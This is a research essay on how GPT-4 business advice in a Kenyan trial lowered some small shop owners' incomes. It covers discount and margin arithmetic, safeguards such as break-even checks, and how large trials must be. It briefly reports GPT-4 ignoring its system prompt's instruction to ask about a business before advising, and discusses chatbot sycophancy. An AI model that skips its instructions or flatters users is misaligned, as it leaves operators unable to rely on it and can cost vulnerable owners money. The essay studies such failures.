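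A business with a 25% margin that cuts its prices by 5% must sell 25% more to make the same profit. If it cuts them by 20%, it must sell 400% more. Once the discount is as large as the margin, no increase in sales is enough. GPT-4 suggested that the Kenyan milk seller give a free litre with every ten, which is a 9% discount. At a 25% margin, he would need to sell 57% more to the customers who took up the offer, some of whom may have been buying ten litres anyway.

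After a discount, it takes a much smaller rise in sales volume to restore revenue than to restore profit. With a 10% discount, volume has to rise by only d/(1 − d), or 11%, to bring in as much money as before. If volume rises by more than 11% but less than 67%, the shop takes in more money but makes less profit, so an owner who judges the discount by the cash in her drawer will think it worked.

Before the Kenyan trial, the average owner had revenue of about 41,000 shillings a month and reported a profit of 19,600, or 48% of that. This was profit after all expenses except the owner's own pay, so the margin on the goods must have been at least 48%. The table uses assumed margins of 55% for such a firm and, for comparison, 25% for a shop with the same revenue that resells packaged food. Amounts are in shillings a month.

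| Extra items sold after a 10% discount | Change in revenue | Change in profit, 25% margin | Change in profit, 55% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4,100 | −4,100 | −4,100 |
| 10% | −400 | −3,500 | −2,300 |
| 30% | +7,000 | −2,300 | +1,400 |
| 70% | +21,700 | +200 | +8,800 |

Two owners can therefore follow the same suggestion equally well, win the same number of customers and get opposite results. If low performers in Kenya had thinner margins than high performers, that could explain part of the split in results even if both groups had equally good judgement. The researchers have not published margins for either group, but they have each owner's revenue and profit, and subtracting profit from revenue would show whether low performers' expenses rose.

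### Thin margins and rough pricing

Many small shops have margins well below 25%. In *Do Small Firms Partially Insure Customers from Price Increases?* (2023), Rudder found that shops in central Tanzania selling staples such as rice, beans and maize flour had average mark-ups of 15% in towns and 19% in villages. If those are percentages of what the shops paid, their margins were about 13% and 16%. To make the same gross profit after a 10% discount, a shop would then have to sell about 330% more units in a town and 170% more in a village.

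An owner may not know how small her margin is. CGAP, an organisation that studies financial services for poor people, reports that many small shopkeepers set prices by adding a few pesos to the cost on the supplier's receipt and leave out related costs. Suppose a shopkeeper buys 12 sachets of shampoo for 60 pesos and sells them for 6 pesos each. She would calculate a margin of 17%. If her bus fare adds half a peso per sachet, her margin is only 8%, and she would lose money if she offered a 10% discount. Owners who forget such costs also overstate their profits, so the 48% in Kenya may be too high.

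Finding a cheaper supplier can raise a shop's profit more than offering customers a discount. For the shop with a 25% margin, buying stock for 5% less would add about 1,500 shillings a month to profit, even with no new customers. Gupta, Samaniego de la Parra and Shenoy (2026) found that shops in Lusaka, Zambia's capital, pay widely different prices for identical goods, even within one market. In a randomised experiment, giving shops price information made them up to 8.7 percentage points more likely to buy from a new supplier.

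Even simple facts about prices had their effect mainly on shops that already bought fairly cheaply and could search for suppliers more easily. Weaker shops in Lusaka mostly seem to have carried on as before, at no new cost, whereas low performers in Kenya lost income.

### Other ways to lose money

The rule for advertising is simpler than the one for discounts. The extra revenue an owner needs is

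spending / m

To break even, an advertisement that costs 1,000 shillings has to bring in 4,000 shillings of extra sales at a 25% margin, or about 1,800 at a 55% margin. An owner who paints her shop for 5,000 shillings needs 20,000 shillings of extra sales at the lower margin. That is plausible over two years but not over the two months of the Kenyan trial. Even so, advertising is unlikely to explain all of the Kenyan loss, because low performers' revenue fell as well as their profit, and advertising raises costs without driving customers away.

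Free delivery is in effect a discount, and it takes a larger share of the margin on small orders. At a 25% margin, a delivery that costs 100 shillings uses up the whole margin on a 400-shilling order, but only 8% of the margin on a 5,000-shilling order. Among the descriptions that Otis and colleagues published, one high performer with the adviser offered free delivery only on purchases of 5,000 shillings or more, while one low performer offered it to all customers within range. The researchers picked these descriptions to illustrate how the groups differed, so the examples don't show how common such choices were.

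New stock can also lose money. If goods spoil, the owner makes a loss once the unsold share exceeds her margin. With a 25% margin, she has to sell three quarters of the yoghurt to recover what she paid for it. Goods that keep, such as shoes, tie up cash that she could have spent on things that sell every week.

For an owner who works alone, trying new ideas also takes time away from selling. If she closes for half a day each week to hand out leaflets or visit suppliers, and her customers go elsewhere, she loses about 8% of her sales. For the firm with a 55% margin, that is around 1,700 shillings a month, close to the average loss among low performers in Kenya. AI can also save time, which 69% of the women surveyed in *Adopted Not Embedded* named as a benefit. Otis and colleagues asked owners how well they managed their time and how often they felt rushed, but found no clear effect of the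 adviser after correcting for the number of tests.

Borrowing to expand can cause the largest losses, as with the second food stall described earlier, because the repayments continue if the new business fails. Borrowing probably explains little of the Kenyan result, because GPT-4 listed microfinance institutions, which make small loans, only about 25 times in nearly 7,000 suggestions. Some owners may still have borrowed without GPT-4 suggesting it.

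### When rivals cut their prices too

A discount on maize flour can attract many customers because the flour next door is much the same, but the neighbour can cut her price too. Suppose the shop with a 25% margin cuts its prices by 10%, sells 70% more and roughly breaks even. If every rival then does the same, customers have no reason to switch, and sales rise only by the extra food people buy in total. Rudder cites an estimate that a 10% fall in the price of maize raises purchases by about 5% in Tanzanian towns and 2% in the countryside. If each shop sold 5% more at the lower price, it would make about 3,800 shillings a month less than before the discounts.

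Many owners avoid starting such a price war. *Social concerns impede price competition among small firms* (Norton, 2026) describes an experiment with 561 food retailers in urban Tanzania. Only 33% were willing to undercut their competitors, even when doing so was certain to raise their profit. The unwilling retailers greatly overestimated how angry others would be. Those who were willing wanted compensation of between 25% and 520% of their usual profit margin on maize flour.

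This reluctance may protect owners from a chatbot that recommends discounts, but it can fade quickly. After the first round of Norton's experiment, 33% more firms were willing to undercut others, and the subsidies they required were 30–39% smaller on average. If a chatbot persuades a few shops to try a discount, it could start price competition that continues without the chatbot's advice.

The number of rivals also matters. *Price-setting Behavior and Competition in Developing Countries* (2018), a study of shops in Lesotho, found price changes consistent with shops quietly keeping prices up when they have few competitors but not when they have many. *Competition and Entry in Agricultural Markets* found that Kenyan maize traders had a median mark-up of 39% and behaved as if they were maximising their profits jointly. New competitors barely lowered prices. An owner who discounts in such a market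 may provoke her rivals to stop keeping prices high, which would hurt her but help her customers.

### Why distinctive firms earn more

An owner can charge more before her customers leave if she sells something her neighbours don't. At a 25% margin, she can raise her price by 10%, lose up to 29% of her sales and make as much profit as before.

*Differentiation in microenterprises* (Carlson, 2023) used the text of business descriptions to measure how far nearly 10,000 very small firms in eight countries differed from their peers. Firms one standard deviation more distinctive had about 11% more revenue and 8% more profit, relative to the average (Mack Institute, *Differentiation in Microenterprise*). This is a correlation, and owners with more money or skill may find it easier to offer something unusual. Carlson has planned an experiment in Zimbabwe to test whether encouraging new owners to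 make their businesses different raises their income.

An experiment in Uganda gives better evidence that advice of this kind can pay. In *Do Marketers Matter for Entrepreneurs?*, Anderson, Chintagunta and colleagues (2021) randomly matched 530 of 930 firms with foreign volunteers, who advised them by video call, phone and text message for two to six months. About a quarter of the volunteers were marketers, who encouraged owners to offer better products at higher prices. Average prices and mark-ups rose at the firms they advised.

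By the final survey, roughly a year after the programme ended, firms that had worked with marketers had monthly sales 51.7% higher than the control group and profits 35.8% higher, a gain of about $80 a month. Firms that had worked with consultants or other professionals did not grow significantly more than the control group. Remote advice can therefore work very well, depending on the kind of advice.

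These firms were stronger than many market stalls. Anderson and colleagues chose them from 4,043 candidates, partly with a scorecard that favoured education, staff and investment. Their average profit was $184 a month. The results also cover only the 605 firms that were still open and gave complete answers. Among them, firms that knew their market better or had more resources gained most from a marketer, much as high performers did best in Kenya.

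Offering a better product is also risky for a weaker owner, because she may have to buy expensive stock before she knows whether anyone wants it. The milk seller's yoghurt, for example, was an attempt to offer something more.

### Why the same percentage loss hurts a poorer household more

Economists often assume that a 1% change in income matters equally to everyone, in which case a 10% loss would hurt a rich owner and a poor one alike. This breaks down when a household has costs it can't reduce. In this invented example, both owners lose a tenth of their income:

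| Monthly income | Food, rent and other essentials | Left over before the loss | Left over after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $70 | $10 | $2 |
| $300 | $150 | $150 | $120 |

The poorer owner loses four fifths of what she had left over, and the richer one loses a fifth. Before the loss, the poorer owner could just afford to repay a loan at $8 a month, but now she can't. With $20 in savings, she could cover the shortfall for about three months.

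Research on food prices suggests that poor households eat less and worse when their savings run out. Rudder cites findings that seasonal price changes add 6% to the cost of a diet in Tanzania and that households respond by eating fewer vegetables and more cheap staples. When maize and rice prices peak, poor households also eat fewer calories. Losing a tenth of its income strains a household's budget at least as much as a 6% rise in the cost of food.

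The owner's other reserve is the money she uses to buy stock. If she takes 1,500 shillings from it to feed her family, she can't buy goods that would have sold for 2,000 at a 25% margin. If she restocks every week and normally sells everything, she loses 500 shillings of profit a week until she puts the money back. A bad month can reduce her income long after she has stopped following the advice that caused it.

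Some shops already absorb losses from rising wholesale prices. When wholesale prices rose by 10%, the village shops in Rudder's study raised their own prices by only about 5.4%, while shops in towns raised theirs by about 9%. A village shop with a 16% margin would lose almost a fifth of its profit on each item. Rudder suggests that village shops may raise prices less partly because of their close ties with customers.

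Otis and colleagues do not report what the owners' families ate, saved or owed, so debt, hunger and lost stock are plausible but unconfirmed consequences of the loss in Kenya.

The poorest owners may also be the least exposed to bad AI advice for now. Caribou found that 29% of self-employed women in its top income group used WhatsApp intensively and effectively for business, compared with 6% in its lowest. AI use followed the same pattern. The poorest owners will become more exposed as chatbots spread, and until then they also miss any benefit from the advice.

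### Literacy, gender and language

No trial has measured whether owners who read poorly lose more from AI advice. The mostly college-educated owners in the Kenyan trial received answers averaging about 167 words. An owner who reads slowly might act on the first suggestion or misunderstand a condition attached to it, or she might give up and lose nothing. A voice adviser would make the answer easier to follow, but she would still need to work out how a discount affects her profit, which people who read well can also find difficult.

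The trial found no clear difference between the adviser's effects on women and men, though it could have missed a large one. Caribou reports that women are less likely than men to own a business or a smartphone, but that among people who have both, similar proportions of women and men use WhatsApp for business. Gaps in access therefore do not imply that women use the tools less well.

Women could still lose more from the same advice if they have less cash to fall back on, or if childcare leaves them less time to fix a mistake. In *Adopted Not Embedded*, 35% of women entrepreneurs said they fully trusted AI tools and 55% said they partly did. The survey included no men, so it cannot show whether women trust AI more or less than men do.

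Language is a separate problem from literacy, since an owner may read Swahili well but English with difficulty. Language models tend to do worse in languages with less written text to learn from, and GiveDirectly's chatbot in Rwanda handled Kinyarwanda unreliably. In Kenya, Otis and colleagues instructed GPT-4 in the system prompt to answer in the language of the question and to use simple English, but they did not report separate effects by language.

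Worse answers would not necessarily cause more harm. An owner is likely to ignore a garbled answer, but she could lose money by following a fluent one that suits shops in another country. To measure how the language of the advice affects income, researchers could randomly assign owners who are comfortable in both Swahili and English to an adviser that answers in one or the other. For owners who speak only Swahili, researchers would need to compare having an adviser with having none.

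### If many owners follow similar advice

The Kenyan trial shows what happens when one shop in a market gets an AI adviser, but not what happens when most of them do. GPT-4 often gave similar advice, suggesting loyalty programmes at least 104 times to about 280 owners. A food stall that gives regular customers every tenth meal free may win some from its neighbours. But if every stall does it, no stall has an advantage and customers pay about 10% less for their meals.

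Wide use of the advice can help or hurt owners as a group, depending on what they copy. A discount mostly moves customers from one shop to another, so its benefit disappears once others match it. Wasting less food or finding a cheaper supplier lowers an owner's costs even if all her neighbours do the same. Gupta and colleagues argue that when shops struggle to find suppliers, their orders can go to less efficient producers, so better information could also lower prices for customers. When researchers trained women across whole markets in Kenya, total sales in those markets grew.

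Price competition would benefit customers, many of whom are also poor. Shops with the thinnest margins would struggle most to survive it, including those whose owners have never used a chatbot. A trial could measure these effects by giving the adviser to a few owners in some markets and most owners in others, then tracking prices and profits at every shop, including those without it.

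## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Low performers lost income even though the Kenyan adviser came with safeguards. Before owners used it, Otis and colleagues explained that a program would write the answers, that some advice could be wrong or unhelpful, and that the program had no current information. They also encouraged owners to describe their business in detail, ask follow-up questions and think carefully about which suggestions to carry out.

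The warning may have reduced the loss, but the trial cannot show by how much because every owner in the AI group received it. In the earlier model of choosing, a general warning might lower an owner's opinion of the average suggestion, but it would not improve her discernment, so she would be no better at identifying the bad ones. It protects her only if it makes her wary enough to ignore most of the suggestions.

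The advice to give details seems to have had little effect. The researchers' model question was 31 words long, about twice as long as the owners' average question.

Nobody appears to have published a trial that added a safeguard to an AI adviser and measured whether low performers earned more. The evidence comes from related programmes, and much of it concerns outcomes other than income.

### Asking before advising

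The system prompt instructed GPT-4 to learn about the business before suggesting anything, but GPT-4 mostly did not. A developer can enforce this step with ordinary software that passes the question to the language model only after collecting the price, the cost and the type of customer.

Educate! has built something similar in Kenya. Its coach calculates users' profit from the sales and expenses they log, flags missing costs and suggests next steps. Educate! reports that the incomes of those who used the coach rose by 62% from before its training bootcamp to after it. It gives no comparison group, and the bootcamp may account for much of the rise. In the Kenyan trial, average profit rose by 28% even among owners who got only links to business guides.

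Answering questions takes the owner's time, and small obstacles can drive people away. In the Tanzanian trial of a voice assistant, one group got both recorded lessons and the assistant. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the assistant's position in the phone menu substantially reduced that group's access to it, so the researchers will rely on the group that got only the assistant. An owner who has to answer five questions about her costs may give up or ask a general chatbot instead.

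An owner who would have followed bad advice is better off without it, so losing users is not always a failure. But a test of such questions should compare everyone who was offered each version. A test that covers only the owners who finish answering will make the questions look better than they are, because those owners are probably more organised than those who quit.

### A sum before a discount

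Before an owner cuts her prices, a break-even check calculates how many more units she would have to sell to make the same profit. Suppose she wants to take 10% off an item that she buys for 75 shillings and sells for 100. The AI adviser asks how many she sells, and she answers 30 a week. It tells her that she would have to sell 50 a week at the lower price to make the same profit, and asks whether she expects to sell that many. Ordinary code can do this calculation more reliably than a language model, and can block any discount at least as large as the margin.

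The researchers who ran the Kenyan trial suggest similar safeguards in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, including decision checklists and warnings about tactics that destroy margins. They have not tested either. The check would cost the provider almost nothing, but it works only if the owner knows her costs. Owners in the Kenyan trial said they followed 13 of 16 good business practices on average, and one of the 16 was working out the cost of each main product. Some probably gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Others may leave out bus fares and spoiled stock, so the adviser should ask about those separately.

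Even a perfect check would have prevented only part of the Kenyan loss, because the additional owners who mentioned discounts or advertising were too few to account for all of it.

### Fewer changes, simple rules and refusals

In the earlier model of choosing, shortening the list of suggestions slightly increases the loss for an owner who chooses badly. Acting on three suggestions instead of one roughly triples that loss, so advising owners to change one thing at a time is better than giving them a shorter list.

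A short list would help if the AI were good at choosing what to put on it. If its discernment were 0.5, the suggestion it ranked highest out of 24 would raise her income by about 2% in the same model. Asking for varied ideas may also help. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* cites an experiment by Boussioux and colleagues in which telling the AI to make each idea different from the previous ones produced significantly better ideas than asking for several at once. However, better ideas do not necessarily earn more money.

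The evidence for simple rules is stronger. A four-hour class on them in Ecuador, taught by a person, raised profits by about 8%. But recorded phone lessons with similar rules had no clear effect on profit in India or the Philippines, and rules from a chatbot may have no more effect than the recordings.

An adviser can also decline to answer when it lacks the facts. Some current models do this far more often than others, so a provider can get part of this safeguard through its choice of model. A flat refusal is of little use to a shopkeeper, but she can act on one that names the missing fact, such as "I can't judge this without knowing the rent." No trial has measured how refusals affect owners' incomes.

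### Doubt and disagreement

Nobody has the records to check how likely a piece of business advice is to work, so an AI adviser's claim that a suggestion is "70% likely to raise your profit" would sound precise without meaning much. Expressing doubt in plain words can still reduce misplaced trust, as it did when Americans judged AI answers to test questions that included the phrase "I am not sure". It would be more useful for the adviser to say what it is unsure about, for example whether sales will reach the 50 a week needed for a discount to raise profit.

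To reduce sycophancy, a provider can have one model rewrite the owner's question neutrally and another answer the rewritten version. A message about the perfect spot for a second stall would become "Should a food seller who makes 20,000 shillings a month borrow 60,000 to open a second stall?" This extra step is short and probably costs a fraction of a cent. The rewritten question should leave out the owner's excitement but keep any evidence, such as customers queuing every morning.

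A cheaper option is to add a line to the system prompt that forbids flattery. GPT-4 did not follow a clear instruction to ask questions, so a provider should not assume that a model will follow this one. The provider can test it by sending the model an enthusiastic message and a doubtful message about the same plan and comparing the answers. Retraining the model would be a more fundamental change, but few charities have the skills or the data to do it.

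Any gain may be modest. In Conlon and Schwardmann's paid decisions, ordinary AI improved people's choices even though it mostly argued their side.

### A small test with a stopping point

GPT-4 did suggest small tests in Kenya. When the milk seller asked about dairy products, its list included starting with a small quantity to see how customers responded, but he chose the option of finding suppliers. The fast-food owner chose the option of trying new dishes one at a time. These are only two owners, but the milk seller's choice shows how easily someone can skip a test when it is one item on a list. An adviser could attach a test to every suggestion, with a time limit, a spending limit and a result that would mean stopping.

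Owners can rarely tell from their total profit whether advice worked, but they can often tell from the sales of one item. For example, the shop that sells 30 of an item a week must sell 50 at the discounted price to earn the same profit. If the discount raises average sales only to 35, sales would reach 50 by chance in about one week in a hundred. A week's trial would almost always show the owner that the discount is a bad one, at a cost of about 225 shillings ($1.40) in lost profit. If the discount raises average sales to 60, the owner would wrongly drop it after a week's trial about one time in ten.

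These figures assume customers come independently of one another. The owner should also not compare a payday week with an ordinary one, and should remember that people may stock up on cheap flour and buy less later. The method does not suit a loyalty programme, which takes months to work, or a loan, which she cannot undo.

The best evidence that people can learn to test ideas comes from richer countries. Otis and colleagues cite *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020), a randomised trial that split 116 Italian startups into two groups. Both groups got ten training sessions on gathering feedback from the market. The researchers also taught one group to write down why an idea should work, predict what they would see if it did, and test the prediction. Over about a year, those founders performed better than the other group and were more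 likely to switch to a different idea.

Camuffo's team later ran four trials with 759 firms and found that founders with this training were more likely to abandon their ideas, which is what a stopping point should achieve. But these founders were mostly deciding whether to launch something new and had teachers. A market trader with a chatbot may need a much simpler version.

### Practice in judging ideas

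Training could also improve discernment directly. Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI*, tested a Google tool in American summer courses for school students. Students worked through business problems, such as checking a list of costs or setting a price, with AI teammates that would not do the work for them and sometimes proposed a flawed product or made a false claim. The control group did the same tasks on worksheets and could use ordinary AI tools.

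The 36 students with the tool averaged 67.6% on their final business plans, compared with 60.5% for the 16 in the control group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 14 points. Students who completed more of the six tasks got higher marks, but keen students would probably have completed more tasks and got higher marks anyway. The researchers had planned to measure students' skills before and after the course, but dropped that analysis because only 24 students had complete scores. The trial therefore does not show that students became better at spotting bad ideas.

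It does show that getting people to practise is hard. Students completed 2.6 tasks on average, and ten of the 36 completed none. In a survey that included other sites, a quarter of the tool's users said they did not enjoy it at all. Small business owners would have even less patience for it, because they have a shop to run.

### A person for the largest decisions

Some decisions, such as taking a loan or buying a new fridge, are too costly to test. An AI adviser can pass these to a person. Educate! has staff who handle the more complex problems and monitor the quality of the coaching. An article on ICTworks, a website about technology and development, describes a plan for a voice AI at Inkomoko, a business-support organisation in East Africa. Between human coaching sessions, the AI would ask women reflective questions and remember their earlier conversations. The plan has no results yet.

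Holtz told Columbia Business School there is "some evidence" that adding human coaches to AI advice can help, but the school's article does not name a study. Trials of human advice alone have had mixed results. Businesses in Uganda gained a lot from working with marketers, but businesses in Ghana had no lasting gains from working with consultants.

The cost depends on how often owners call. In a hypothetical example, an adviser is paid $600 a month and takes 200 calls, so each call costs $3. If each owner calls twice a year, this adds $6 to a running cost of perhaps $5. The total is still far cheaper than a course. But few owners in Kenya seem to have borrowed on GPT-4's advice, so the calls would mainly prevent rare, severe losses. The average loss might hardly change.

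Only the first two rows of this table involve an AI business adviser:

| Safeguard | Closest test | Effect on firms' income |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Kenyan trial, all AI users | low performers still lost; no comparison without the warning |
| Daily record of sales and costs | Educate!, Kenya | incomes rose, but no control group |
| Break-even check | none found | unknown |
| Simple rules in class | Ecuador | profit up about 8% |
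| Simple rules by phone | India and the Philippines | no clear effect |
| Stated uncertainty | test questions, United States | not measured |
| Teaching founders to test ideas | Italian startups | better performance |
| Practice with flawed ideas | school students, United States | not measured |
| Human advice | Uganda and Ghana | profit up about 36% in Uganda; no lasting effect in Ghana |

### How many owners a trial needs

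A provider needs to measure the income of weaker owners separately to know whether its safeguards work. The researchers in the Kenya study recommend auditing who uses the tool, what users ask and receive, and whether their decisions turn out well. Audits of usage and conversations would have found little wrong in Kenya, because low and high performers used the adviser in similar ways and got similar answers.

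Comparing groups takes more owners than measuring an average. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) sets out the reason. Suppose a trial has N owners, half of them with the adviser, and outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect is the difference between two means, each from N/2 owners, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

To compare low and high performers, researchers subtract one group's effect from the other's. That involves four means, each from only N/4 owners:

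√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error is twice as large. Halving it again takes four times as many owners, so a trial needs four times the sample to detect a difference as large as the average effect. If the difference is half as large, it needs 16 times the sample. The table shows the number of owners for an 80% chance of detecting each quantity with one survey:

| Effect on low performers (s.d.) | Effect on high performers (s.d.) | Owners to detect the average | Owners to detect the difference |
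|---|---|---|---|
| +0.075 | +0.125 | 3,100 | 50,000 |
| +0.05 | +0.15 | 3,100 | 12,500 |
| 0 | +0.20 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| −0.05 | +0.25 | 3,100 | 1,400 |

If an adviser raises average income but makes the weaker half of owners poorer, its effects on the two halves must differ by more than twice the average effect. A trial large enough to detect the average effect can therefore also detect that difference. Proving that the weaker half loses income is harder, and in the last row would take about 25,000 owners if incomes varied equally in both halves.

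In Kenya, low performers' incomes varied much less than high performers', and the researchers surveyed everyone several times. Both make losses among low performers easier to detect. With the same design, about 300 low performers would be enough to detect a loss as large as the Kenyan estimate, and about 1,200 to detect a loss half as large. A provider that mainly wants to know whether it is harming weaker owners should therefore recruit mostly weaker owners and survey them often.

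Small trials can also be falsely reassuring. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that a test for differences between groups often finds none simply because the trial is too small. The Tanzanian researchers expect to detect effects of 0.32 standard deviations among women or men separately, but say that the trial cannot precisely test whether the two effects differ.

### Staged release and a rule for stopping

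A provider can run a trial during the launch by giving the adviser to a random half of applicants first. The other half get it after the final survey, as in Balmaceda and Ronconi's trial of an AI course in Chile. With 4,000 owners and surveys like the Kenyan ones, the confidence interval for the effect on low performers would extend about 2% of the average owner's income on either side of the estimate. Paying owners at the Kenyan rate would cost about $25,000, excluding staff costs.

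The provider should decide in advance which results would make it pause or expand. It could, for example, pause new sign-ups if the whole interval for low performers is below zero, and expand only if the interval rules out a loss of more than 5%. The Kenyan result would have triggered the pause. The provider should also fix the number of checks in advance, because testing five times at the usual 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. A false alarm would delay a useful tool, although missing a real loss could affect millions of people.

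### When to measure profit

Development organisations agree that AI tools need evaluation but differ on when to measure their final effects. In April 2026, a group of experts convened by the Center for Global Development, a research institute, released a playbook with four levels of evaluation. The first two cover whether the model works as intended and whether the product keeps its users. The third covers changes in what users think, feel and do, and the fourth covers development outcomes such as income.

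J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* recommends that funders match their demands to a product's stage and not ask for impact evaluations too early. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* places the impact evaluation sooner, with a trial to establish the product's basic effect once it works. Developers would then compare new versions, using quicker measures where necessary, and run another full trial when the product, its users or the world has changed enough.

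IDinsight's order suits business advice better. A careful check of the model might have caught GPT-4 skipping its questions in Kenya, but the adviser would have looked good on the second and third levels because most owners used it and it influenced what they changed. A developer who then picked new versions by how many messages owners sent could easily choose one that lost owners more money.

J-PAL's caution is still reasonable for a first pilot with 50 users. That is far too few to measure profit, and a full trial of a prototype may be out of date before it ends. A profit trial is best run before an organisation expands from hundreds of users to many thousands. The organisation has to plan the trial early, because no control group is left once everyone has the tool. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* similarly advises officials to consult evaluation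 specialists as early as possible in the design.

### What the law requires

Legal duties cover little of this harm. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Participants in the Kenyan study were told this, and low performers still lost money.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 governs how a provider collects and uses owners' names, phone numbers or sales figures if its AI adviser stores them. It also gives people rights over decisions that software makes about them without human involvement. These rights fit a program that rejects loan applications better than one that suggests a discount, because the owner decides whether to offer the discount. The Act does not require a provider to check whether its advice makes people poorer. An owner who sued would have to show that the advice caused her loss, which is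 very hard for a single shop whose profits change every month.

### Whether to restrict access

If the adviser makes weaker owners poorer on average, a provider could refuse to serve them. The case for refusal is strengthened because most owners cannot tell when a chatbot is costing them money, while a provider that has read the Kenyan results knows about the risk.

Earlier performance is a poor basis for deciding whom to exclude. The machine-learning analysis of the Kenyan trial divided owners into a half that lost on average and a half that gained. For every 100 owners, barring low performers would exclude about 33 from the losing half and 17 from the gaining half, while another 17 from the losing half would still have access. An owner near the median could fall on either side of the cutoff depending on the month, and anyone could get in by overstating her profit.

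An owner who is turned away can use the same phone to open a general chatbot that has neither the local prompt nor any of the safeguards. She would also lose whatever else the adviser offers, such as help with the family conflicts that GiveDirectly's users in Rwanda asked about. The evidence of harm covers only business advice.

A charity can let weaker owners use the adviser without advertising or subsidising it, since it may reduce their income by a tenth. The charity could also tell them what happened in Kenya, including that owners in the lower half lost money and that many of them made less than $65 a month. Unlike the original warning, this would let an owner compare herself with the people who lost money. It might fail too, and a trial could test this by randomly giving owners one warning or the other.

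A provider that wants a firm limit can restrict the advice and leave access open to everyone. It could withhold suggestions about discounts until an owner has entered her costs, and send every question about a large loan to a person. The provider would not have to sort owners into weak and strong, and an owner who already knows her margin would need only a minute to enter her costs.
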